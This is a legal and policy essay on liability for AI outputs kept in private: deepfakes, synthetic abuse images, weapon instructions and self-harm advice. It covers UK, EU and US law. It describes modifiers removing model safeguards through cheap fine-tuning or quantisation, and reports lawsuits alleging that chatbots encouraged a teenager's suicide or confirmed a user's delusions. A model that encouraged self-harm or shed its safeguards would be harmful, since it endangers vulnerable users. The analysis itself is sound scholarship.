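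In *R v G* and *R v J* (2009), the House of Lords held that section 58 covers only information that by its nature calls for an explanation, which excludes an ordinary street map, and that the defendant must know what kind of information he has. G, a prisoner with a serious mental illness, said he had collected information about explosives to provoke the prison staff, and the judges held that this wasn't a reasonable excuse. A user who generated bomb instructions just to see whether the model would refuse would have a more sympathetic excuse, but a jury might not accept it.

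A local user's guilt under section 58 may depend on his software. If he only reads the answer on screen and his program saves nothing, he has viewed it without using the internet and may have made no record. But many chat programs save conversations automatically, and a saved conversation is an electronic record that he possesses. The prosecution must also prove that the text was likely to be useful, so instructions that the model got badly wrong might not count.

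Other jurisdictions mostly require a plan to commit a crime. EU terrorism rules cover people who teach themselves to make weapons in order to commit a terrorist offence. In 2017, France's Constitutional Council twice struck down an offence of habitually visiting terrorist websites. A US statute punishes people who teach or pass on bomb-making information knowing or intending that someone will use it in a crime, so it does not cover a user who reads the instructions without sharing them. Canada and South Korea appear to have no general offence of keeping weapon instructions without a criminal purpose, though a prosecutor in either country could use the file as evidence of a plan.

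In Case D, the user who receives harmful advice has committed no crime in any of these places. Offences of encouraging suicide or self-harm apply to people who encourage someone else.

### The four cases compared

In the table, the user is an adult who made the material at home and showed it to nobody. Case B is a realistic image made without a photograph of any real child.

| Jurisdiction | Case A: intimate deepfake of an adult | Case B: image of a child who does not exist | Case C: weapon instructions | Case D: text that harms the user |
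|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Unlawful to make; generally lawful to keep | Unlawful to make or keep | Unlawful to keep if useful to a terrorist, unless the user has a reasonable excuse | Lawful |
| South Korea | Unlawful to make, keep or view | Unlawful to make or keep | Probably lawful without a criminal purpose | Lawful |
| European Union | Lawful under EU rules; national law may be stricter | Unlawful, except where a member state exempts private use; the revised directive appears to end that option | Unlawful with a terrorist purpose; otherwise left to national law | Lawful |
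| Canada | Lawful | Unsettled, because courts have not clearly applied *Sharpe* to generated images | Probably lawful without a criminal purpose | Lawful |
| United States | Lawful in most states; unlawful to make in Texas, subject to the First Amendment | Unsettled: *Anderegg* protects keeping obscene images at home, but prosecutors can still charge the making | Probably lawful without a criminal purpose | Lawful |

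## Is the developer liable for what users make in private?

A developer seldom commits a crime by publishing a general-purpose model, even if a user later does something illegal with it. But a person injured by an output can sue the developer for compensation, usually for negligence. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability (civil liability for a wrong other than breach of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. The claimant has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and carelessly breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. While an output stays private, claims in Cases A to C usually fail because no one has been injured, but in Case D the user is injured.

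### Duty, breach and causation

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. They owe it to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. AI developers therefore already have this duty without any new statute, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. But the duty is much narrower when the injury is only emotional or financial, and courts sometimes refuse to impose it for policy reasons. American courts have held, for example, that car dealers needn't check whether their customers have driving licences.

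Courts are especially cautious about imposing liability when the immediate cause of the injury is somebody else's deliberate wrongdoing. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish case, the House of Lords held that the owners of an empty cinema weren't liable when vandals started a fire there that damaged neighbouring buildings. But in 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that whoever keeps material such as anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. The widow of a man killed in the 2001 anthrax attacks had claimed that the spores came from a laboratory with poor security. A developer whose model could help someone make a similar weapon has supplied information rather than spores, but unlike the laboratory, it did so deliberately.

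A court decides whether a developer breached its duty by comparing what it did with what a reasonable developer would have done. For a local model, this mostly means decisions made before release, because the developer can't change users' copies afterwards. For example, it might have left abuse images in the training data or skipped tests for dangerous abilities. The developer may also have to warn people about faults it discovers after release. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

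A claimant could even argue that publishing the weights was itself careless, since a hosted model would have let the developer correct its mistakes. The developer could answer that a court must also weigh the benefits of open release. Ramakrishnan mentions independent safety research, which often requires direct access to the weights, and less concentration of power in a few large companies.

The claimant must then show that the injury wouldn't have happened without the developer's carelessness. A man who made a deepfake with one image model could often have made it with another, and the developer will say so. Evidence is also scarce because no provider has a log of the prompt. If the user has deleted the model, nobody may be able to tell which one he used. American courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some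 of their daughters. The daughters often couldn't find out whose pills their mothers had taken, so in 1980 California's Supreme Court let them claim from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. That solution suits image models badly because, unlike the pills, they aren't all alike, and some developers may have been careful while others weren't.

Judges can be more lenient about proof of causation when the defendant was plainly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if conduct was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind then happened, a jury may infer that the conduct caused it. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be similarly lenient with claimants who have strong evidence that an AI developer was careless.

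The developer may still argue that the user's deliberate crime was the real cause, which lawyers call an intervening cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts now tend to accept this argument only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen the crime. Developers will find that hard to claim, because AI companies have publicly acknowledged that people may misuse their models. But judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. American states have disagreed about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and they may disagree about AI developers too.

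### Injury while the file stays hidden

A negligence claim requires damage, whereas a court can order a trespasser who did no damage to pay a token sum. The wrong that Kirkpatrick finds in a secret deepfake resembles that kind of trespass. If courts adopted his view, the person depicted in Case A might have a claim against the user for taking a liberty with her likeness, but she would still have no negligence claim against the developer.

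A woman shown in an intimate deepfake on a stranger's laptop is exposed to the risk of a leak, but a risk isn't usually an injury in law. In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed harmless patches of thickened tissue around their lungs. The patches showed that they were at greater risk of serious disease. The House of Lords refused compensation for the patches, the risk and the workers' anxiety about it. If the woman learns of the deepfake and worries that the stranger may post it, she is in much the same position as those workers.

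If he does post it, she suffers real harm, but much of it may be distress, and the duty of care for distress is narrow. Ramakrishnan thinks American negligence law leaves a gap here for harmful AI behaviour. He proposes that developers should have a duty to avoid releasing models that do things which would be torts or crimes if a person did them. His main examples are a sales agent that defrauds a customer and a chatbot that sexualises a conversation with a child, so he is mostly concerned with models that misbehave on their own. An image model in Case A does what the user asked. Read literally, the proposal might still cover it in a place like England, where a human artist who made the same realistic image for a client would commit an offence.

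In Case B, nobody could bring a claim over the user's image. The people whose photographs trained the model may have complaints about the training, but they couldn't prove that the image added to their injury. In Case C, the possible claimants are the victims of an attack that hasn't happened. In Case D, a user who hurts themselves in private after following a model's advice has a complete claim if they can prove the elements other than injury.

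### An invented calculation

Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause. If a precaution would only reduce the risk, its burden is compared with the expected loss it would prevent.

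The following numbers are invented. Suppose a million people download an image model, and 10,000 of them each make one intimate deepfake of someone they know. In 500 cases the user shares the image or someone finds it, and the person depicted suffers a loss worth £20,000. A court would probably assign no loss to the other 9,500 images, which stay hidden, but suppose each counts as a loss of £100.

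| | Images | Loss per image | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that stay hidden | 9,500 | £100 | £950,000 |
| Images that get out | 500 | £20,000 | £10,000,000 |

The images that get out are 5% of the total but account for about 91% of the loss. Suppose the developer could have removed sexual material from the training data for £2 million, including the inconvenience to people with lawful uses for it. If that would have prevented 30% of the deepfakes, it would have avoided a loss of about £3.3 million, and the developer was negligent not to remove the material. If every image had stayed hidden, the total loss would have been only £1 million. Removing the material would then have avoided a loss of £300,000, and the developer could reasonably have left it in.

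The value of the precaution also depends on how hard it is to undo. If people modifying the model could easily restore what the developer had removed, so that the precaution prevented only 10% of the deepfakes, it would have cost nearly twice the loss of about £1.1 million that it avoided.

For weapon instructions, the loss in the formula is one very large one instead of many small ones. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that somebody uses the model to carry out an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and that the attack kills a thousand people. If the court values each death at £2 million, the expected loss is £2 million. All of that loss comes from somebody acting on the text. In Case D, by contrast, the expected loss is the same whether or not anyone else sees the conversation.

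Courts rarely have such figures, and juries often decide by impression. The formula also ignores any wrong that causes no loss, so someone who agrees with Kirkpatrick will think it undervalues the hidden images. I valued them at £100 each only to show how little they contribute unless a court values them much more highly.

### Does giving a model away lower the standard of care?

Some people assume that open-weight developers who charge nothing for their models owe less to anyone the models injure. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces this assumption to charitable immunity, a now-discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. A generous motive and a large public benefit don't remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care. In an earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (2025), Choi compares donated code to donated food and blood. At common law, it made no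 difference that tainted food was a gift. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. A 1996 federal law, for instance, covers people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or mean to cause harm.

The comparison with donated food fits Case D best. Someone who eats tainted food has used the gift as the donor intended, and so has someone who asks a chatbot for advice. The user in Case A has done something more like poisoning another person's meal with a donated ingredient. Choi's argument shows that a developer can't escape a claim just because the model was free, but not that the developer is liable for every deliberate misuse.

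Some scholars would go further than Choi and hold developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan responds by imagining a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, which he thinks no court would accept. The rule would also make developers bear all the costs of their models while other people enjoyed many of the benefits. This objection seems strongest for developers who give their models away, since they earn the least from them.

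Gabriel Weil, a defender of strict liability, answers that governments should subsidise AI's wider benefits directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a developer treats a particular request. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused a piece of code would still train the model to refuse to write it, even though most people who asked for it were harmless. A narrower rule covering only abnormally dangerous abilities would avoid some of these problems, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line without considering how risky and how justified the release was, as they already do in negligence cases.

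Ramakrishnan admits that negligence liability has a serious defect of its own. It can discourage developers from testing their models thoroughly, because any danger they find becomes evidence that a claimant can use. He concludes that liability can't replace regulation before release.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI reach a similar conclusion in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which considers the risks of modifying existing models and mainly discusses regulation in Britain and the EU. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of what the original training cost, and it can make a model more capable as well as weaken its safeguards. Modifiers are also many and varied, and they often don't know how the original model was trained. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend that any rules for original developers should require them to reduce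 the risks from later changes, with direct duties for modifiers kept as a fallback. Courts could use such rules when deciding what reasonable care requires. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that there are surprisingly few verified examples of harm from modified models, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing project Drupal, would divide responsibility more evenly. In *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 post on his website, he argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. The developer controls training, testing and release, and the host controls what it checks and who can download models. The maker of a product controls what the model can do inside it, and the user controls whether they deliberately misuse the model. Buytaert compares this with drink-driving. The driver is responsible,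 but in many American states a bar that served a visibly drunk customer may also have to pay.

Local use is a hard case for developers' critics because the developer of a local model can't see the user, whereas a barman can see the customer. Buytaert's principle sensibly puts most of the blame on the user in Case A, but a court can't decide from control alone how much testing was enough. The principle also needs care in Case D. A suicidal teenager controls the conversation in the sense that they could close the program, but Buytaert holds users responsible only for deliberate misuse, which doesn't include asking for help.

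Critics of wider liability worry about its effect on open models generally. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to proposals in several American states that would codify or expand developers' liability for misuse and modification. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, suggests protecting developers who meet recognised best practices, or letting developers and customers divide the risk by contract. The best-practice protection could work for open-weight models, but a contract can't help the person depicted in Case A, who never agreed to it.

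### Gun makers, file-sharing and internet providers

American courts have often considered whether a supplier is responsible for what customers do with a lawful product. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*). According to the law firm Weil's summary, *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025), the justices required conscious and culpable participation in somebody else's wrongdoing. A merchant doesn't meet that standard merely by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

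The decision helps AI developers less than it may seem. Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because a federal statute protects gun manufacturers from most ordinary claims, and no such statute protects AI developers. Even gun manufacturers aren't fully protected. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court allowed families of the Sandy Hook shooting victims to sue Remington over how it had marketed the rifle, and the case settled for $73 million in 2022.

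Marketing was also decisive in the leading case on file-sharing software, *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). The Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for the infringement that results. Grokster and a similar company had courted former users of Napster, a service that courts had stopped for infringement, and they earned more from advertising as more people used their software. The justices treated the companies' lack of any effort to filter out copyrighted files as further evidence of intent, but said it wouldn't be enough by itself if the product had substantial lawful uses. On that reasoning, releasing an image model without safeguards wouldn't alone make a developer liable for what users make, but advertising it as a way to make fake nudes of classmates might.

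In March 2026 the Court narrowed this kind of liability further in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music, and the justices unanimously ruled for Cox. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Court held that a provider is liable only if it actively encourages infringement or offers a service with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use, and that merely knowing about the infringement isn't enough. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept other forms of secondary liability.

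Cox knew far more about its customers than the developer of a local model does. It had received notices about particular accounts and could have disconnected them. If copyright law is a guide, the developer of a general-purpose image model is well protected, and so is a host that offers thousands of models for different uses. A modifier who publishes a version trained to make nude pictures of a named actress is in a much weaker position, because it is hard to think of a substantial lawful use for that version.

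American courts require something close to a shared purpose before they hold someone liable for joining in another person's wrong. Negligence does not require a shared purpose, so a developer who was not complicit in a user's wrong could still be liable if its carelessness injured someone and the court found that it owed that person a duty.

### Suits over chatbots and self-harm

The lawsuits closest to Case D concern hosted chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and held that the chatbot was a product for product liability purposes. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

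OpenAI faces a larger group of claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself, sued it in California in August 2025, and seven more suits followed on a single day in November. Another, filed in December, concerns a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. In the Raine case, OpenAI has disputed causation by arguing that the teenager was already mentally ill. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes that courts have only started to adjudicate such suits.

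A family suing over a local model would have a harder case in some ways. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's own systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages about self-harm and that nobody stepped in. The developer of a local model doesn't see users' messages, so the family would have to show that the developer was careless before release. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer publishes a model's weights without testing whether it encourages self-harm, and a teenager downloads the model, which induces them to hurt themselves. He thinks negligence would cover this unless a court made an exception for policy reasons. Product liability would apply only if the release was commercial, which is arguable when a company gives a model away to help sell something else.

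The family would also need to show that the fault lay in the original model. The teenager might have been using a version that a stranger had fine-tuned, or one that had lost some of its refusals through quantisation. In one respect this is easier to investigate with a local model, because the original weights of an open-weight model usually remain available, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model. An expert can run the teenager's saved conversation through both the original and the altered version. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) recommends this kind of comparison for deciding whether the original developer or a later modifier introduced a fault. The result won't always be conclusive, because models give varied answers, and the test is possible only if the teenager's computer kept the conversation.

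Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the behaviour alone when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by urging a child to commit suicide. He wouldn't allow that inference after every tragic outcome. In one of his examples, a user truthfully tells the model that he is a lawyer researching liability for AI, discusses suicide with it at length, learns the height of nearby bridges and then kills himself. The developer should be liable only if it was careless, because making it pay regardless would push developers to make their models refuse useful conversations.

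Some courts have also treated suicide as the person's own deliberate act, which breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, for instance where the defendant's conduct caused the mental illness that led to the suicide. A family might argue that this exception covers a model that isolated a teenager for months, but it probably wouldn't cover a single bad answer to someone who was already planning to die.

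### The EU's new product liability rules

A European user in Case D may not have to prove carelessness. A revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but courts can presume some of this when the technical evidence is too complex. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability in its terms, and it remains fully liable even if someone else's act also contributed to the damage.

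The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. An invasion of privacy doesn't count by itself. The person depicted in Case A would therefore need a diagnosed illness to claim, and Cases B and C would still have no claimant.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby is exempt. A company that charges for a model is not exempt, nor is a company that takes users' personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is harder to say whether the exemption covers a large company that gives its weights away but profits from cloud services or from the model's reputation. The licence may matter too,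 because a model that people can download but may not freely use or modify might not count as open-source software. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to debates that sort every AI system into "open" or "closed", and a court applying this exemption will have to make finer distinctions.

A business that builds an exempt model into its own product is liable for the model's defects. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also becomes its manufacturer. Roughly, a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety rules or, where they set none, if it changes what the product does in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen and creates or increases a danger.

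Hacker and Holweg want the same test to decide when a modifier becomes a "provider" under the AI Act and a "manufacturer" under the directive. The test would consider both how much computing power the change used and what new risks it created. The risk assessment matters most here, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power and can greatly change its behaviour.

The directive covers commercial modifiers, but the person who removes a model's safeguards is often an anonymous hobbyist who gives the result away. That hobbyist is probably exempt and would seldom be able to pay damages. The injured user would then have to claim against the original developer, who could reply that the model wasn't defective when the company released it. Courts haven't settled whether a model is defective because its safeguards are so easy to remove. Models released before the deadline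 mostly fall under the old rules.

### Blame when the user has broken no law

A developer that escapes liability because a file stayed private is lucky, since it doesn't control what the user does with the file. Suppose two companies with the same information release equally careless image models. A user of one model posts his deepfakes, while a user of the other never shows his to anyone. Only the first company faces a claim. If developers deserve blame for knowingly putting other people at risk, both companies deserve the same amount.

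Whether a developer is to blame depends on what it knew, how common and serious the misuse was, what it could have done about it, and what lawful users would have lost as a result. Knowing that some people will misuse a model isn't enough, or every camera maker would be at fault for voyeurism. A company that knew its model was popular for making sexual images of real people, and could easily have prevented many of them, has a poor excuse for doing nothing.

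Complicity, by contrast, means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that it comes in degrees, which depend on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper was for helping, how much the help contributed, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model contributes a lot to Case A, because the image might not exist without the model, but doesn't share the user's purpose or know about him. A modifier who trains a model to undress women shares the purpose and knows what the help is for. That resembles the involvement Simester and von Hirsch require before holding one person responsible for another's choice.

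In criminal law, there generally has to be a crime for someone to be an accomplice, but a person can be morally complicit in a wrong even where it is legal. A man who keeps an intimate deepfake in Canada has broken no law, but if Benn and Kirkpatrick are right, he has wronged the woman in it, and the modifier who made this easy for him shares some of the blame. Someone who thinks the private image is no worse than a fantasy will disagree, and should also conclude that the modifier isn't complicit in it. The modifier could still be at fault for images that other users post.

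In Case B, the developer's complicity depends on whether the user wrongs anyone, which is disputed when no real child is involved. A developer who trained on photographs of abuse is to blame for that regardless of what users make. In Case C, a curious reader does nothing wrong, so the developer cannot be complicit. The developer's fault, if any, is endangering strangers by making the instructions available to everyone, including the few who would use them.

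Developers often reply that somebody else would have released a similar model within months. That may be true, and it weakens the argument for withholding a model altogether, since the people at risk would gain only a short delay and lawful users would lose something valuable. But it is a much worse excuse for leaving out a precaution that takes little effort, because if every developer reasoned this way, nobody would take the precaution.

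The user in Case D has wronged nobody, so complicity doesn't apply here either. If the developer is to blame, it is for carelessness towards the user, as the maker of a faulty heater is to blame when it poisons the family that bought it. Privacy doesn't weaken that complaint, and it means nobody else is there who might notice something going wrong.

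## When is making, supplying or owning the model itself unlawful?

Offences of creating or keeping an image apply only once somebody has made one, and a civil claim usually requires that the image has injured someone. A person who trains a model to produce abuse images and sells copies, but never generates an image, may therefore escape both kinds of liability. In 2026 Britain and the EU each passed laws aimed at the model. The British laws create tool offences, which make it a crime to make, supply or sometimes possess a program that produces forbidden material. The EU added a ban to the AI Act, its general law on AI from 2024, and regulators will enforce the ban mainly through fines.

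### How many altered models are there?

Most models altered to show a particular person are small add-on files. A modifier makes one with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjusts their effect. When the user loads the add-on with the original model, they can draw a face or body that the original could not.

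*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the best count of model variants made to reproduce an identifiable person. They searched model descriptions on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site where hobbyists exchange image models, and found almost 35,000 such variants publicly available. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the variants, ranging from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Training a variant took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

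These figures don't measure how many people make intimate deepfakes. One person may download dozens of variants, and a model of an actress's face can also produce an ordinary portrait, although Hawkins and colleagues found that many of the models' descriptions indicated sexual use. The count also leaves out unpublished models, which matter most for Case A because a man who wants pictures of a colleague has little reason to upload the model.

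No comparable count exists for child abuse images. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found one anonymous webpage with links to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. According to the factsheet, offenders train such models on large collections of abuse images or on pictures of one child, and some sell the models at a considerable profit.

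When a site removes models, users can upload them elsewhere. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

### Models made for child abuse images

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 72, inserts a new section 46A into the Sexual Offences Act 2003, the main statute on sexual crime in England and Wales. Section 46A makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating child abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which it calls a "CSA image-generator" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse). The maximum sentence is five years.

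Parliament defined these terms widely. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. It need only facilitate the creation of the images, so an add-on file counts even though it cannot generate images by itself. The images include realistic pictures of children who don't exist and the drawings that the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 prohibits, so a model trained to produce obscene cartoons of imaginary children would count as a generator.

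English law already allows up to ten years in prison for making a realistic image of this kind, so section 46A adds little against a user who has many such images on their laptop. It matters more against someone who has the model but has deleted the images or not yet made any, and against someone who modifies models but only sells them to others.

Whether the offence covers a general image model depends on the words "for use". Many general models could produce an illegal picture with the right prompt, but nobody made them for that purpose. The government's factsheet says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and that it targets people who optimise models specifically for abuse images. But Section 46A contains no exemption for developers, and a factsheet doesn't bind a court. Developers are relying on judges to read "for use" as referring to the maker's purpose, which is the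 natural reading.

A model trained for adult pornography is harder to classify, because its maker had a lawful aim but it may produce abuse images as readily as one an offender trained to make them. A later user can also adapt a model for a different purpose. An English prosecutor could argue that Steven Anderegg, by adding components to his copy of Stable Diffusion, adapted it for creating abuse images, even if the people who published the components meant them for pictures of adults.

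The defences put the burden of proof on the defendant. Someone who possesses a generator can avoid conviction by proving that another person sent it without being asked and that they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone who possesses or supplies one can also avoid conviction by proving that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A person who downloads a model with an innocent name would therefore have to prove that they were deceived. Someone who finds a partner's model on a shared laptop is in a worse position if a court decides that they possess it, because nobody sent it to them and they now know what it does.

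Further defences cover people investigating crime, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety rules. There is no general defence for research. The older offence of possessing abuse images allows a defendant to prove a legitimate reason, but section 46A does not, so an academic who downloads a generator to study it would commit an offence. The factsheet describes a separate power that lets ministers authorise suitable organisations to hold generators, for instance to test what they can do.

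Section 46A does not appear to be in force yet. It was still marked as prospective in the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* in late August. Powell's *MOJ circular* reports that a Ministry of Justice circular in November announced the start of several other sexual offences in the Act, including new ones on extreme pornography, but not this one. Once the section is in force, anyone who still has a generator will commit an offence by keeping it, though people who adapted models earlier can't be prosecuted for the adaptation. Someone who trained a model on photographs of abuse has already committed a crime, because the training required possessing the photographs.

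### Models made for fake nudes of adults

The corresponding offence for images of adults has been in force since 29 June 2026. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) added section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act, which makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images". Section 66E already bans creating these realistic fake images without consent. The maximum sentence under section 66I is three years. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, calls these generators "nudification tools".

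Under section 66I, unlike section 46A, the court asks whether a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would think that the defendant had made or supplied the thing for use as a generator. Older tool offences usually depend on what the defendant knew or intended. Under the Fraud Act 2006, for example, a person who makes or supplies an article commits a crime only if they know it is designed or adapted for fraud or intend it to be used for fraud. Under section 66I, someone who modifies a model and sincerely regards it as an art project can be guilty if its name, sample pictures and training photographs would lead a reasonable person to think it was made for use as a generator.

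Consent is relevant only as part of the defence. A program that makes realistic nudes of performers who have agreed to them is still a generator, so its maker commits the offence unless they can prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people using it without consent. A website could ask the person depicted to confirm their identity and agreement before it produces anything, but someone who publishes a downloadable file can't check who is in the user's photographs. A court might decide that licence terms and a warning were enough, or that the only reasonable step was not to publish the file. The wording "all reasonable steps" favours the stricter view, at least for a model whose only purpose is nudity.

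Possession is not an offence under section 66I. Someone who receives a nudifying model from a friend, or kept one they adapted before 29 June, may lawfully have it on their computer until they use it on a person who hasn't consented. This matches English law on the images themselves, which generally punishes possession of child abuse images but not of intimate deepfakes of adults. A better reason for the difference is that adults can consent to sexual images of themselves and children can't, so a tool for adult images may have an innocent use. Asking someone else to adapt a model is riskier, because intentionally encouraging an offence is itself a crime in England.

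A local user who adapts a model only for himself is probably guilty under section 66I. If the model is for abuse images, he will be guilty under section 46A once it takes effect. Neither section requires him to offer the result to anyone. If he trains an add-on on twenty photographs of a colleague to produce nudes of her, he has made a thing for use as a generator, and he would struggle to prove that he took steps to prevent the use he had planned.

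Adapting the model carries up to three years in prison, compared with up to six months for creating the image. There is a three-year deadline for prosecuting the creation of the image, but no time limit for prosecuting the adaptation. Attempting to adapt the model is also a crime, because the Crown Court can try section 66I offences, whereas attempting to create the image is not. Someone whose training run crashes before it finishes could therefore be guilty of an attempt.

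Suppose a second man wants the same picture of the same colleague but gives some of the photographs to an unaltered model, such as FLUX 3 Image Klein, as reference images. He faces only the six-month offence because he hasn't adapted a model, yet he is no less to blame than the man who trained the add-on. Both men can keep making pictures, and both can pass on what they use to make them, whether that is the adapted model or the photographs, so the adapted model is not more dangerous in either respect. A longer sentence makes sense for people who publish adapted models, since each copy may be used against many women. For people who keep them private, the longer sentence depends on a technical choice that makes no difference to the woman in the picture, and better image editing is making adaptation less necessary.

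Both British offences also apply to acts abroad by UK nationals and by companies formed in the UK. A company director who consents to or connives at the offence is guilty along with the company. An offender sentenced to at least twelve months under either section must register with the police as a sex offender.

### The EU's ban on AI systems

The EU added its ban on sexual deepfake systems late in negotiations over the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Commission had proposed mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* that member states added the ban to their position in March 2026, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the package. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the final text on 8 July, according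 to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). It was published on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December.

The AI Act's new provisions, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibit marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that produces or alters realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks either rule faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act sets the limit at the lower of the two.

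Read literally, these provisions could cover any image model capable of drawing a naked person. The legislators explained the limits in the recitals, the numbered statements of reasons at the start of an EU law. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. They are the most useful guide to this ban because the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's prohibited practices predate it. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces them.

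According to recital 12, a provider (roughly, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market) breaks the rule if it intended the system to generate the forbidden material. It also breaks the rule if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The rule would cover a model that reliably produces nude images of a named celebrity on a simple request, even if its developer advertised it for designing posters, but not one that accidentally produces one illegal picture in a million attempts.

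The recital's examples of suitable measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider has to allow for foreseeable misuse, including circumvention "without significant technical modification". For open-weight models, whether the measures are adequate depends almost entirely on what counts as significant technical modification.

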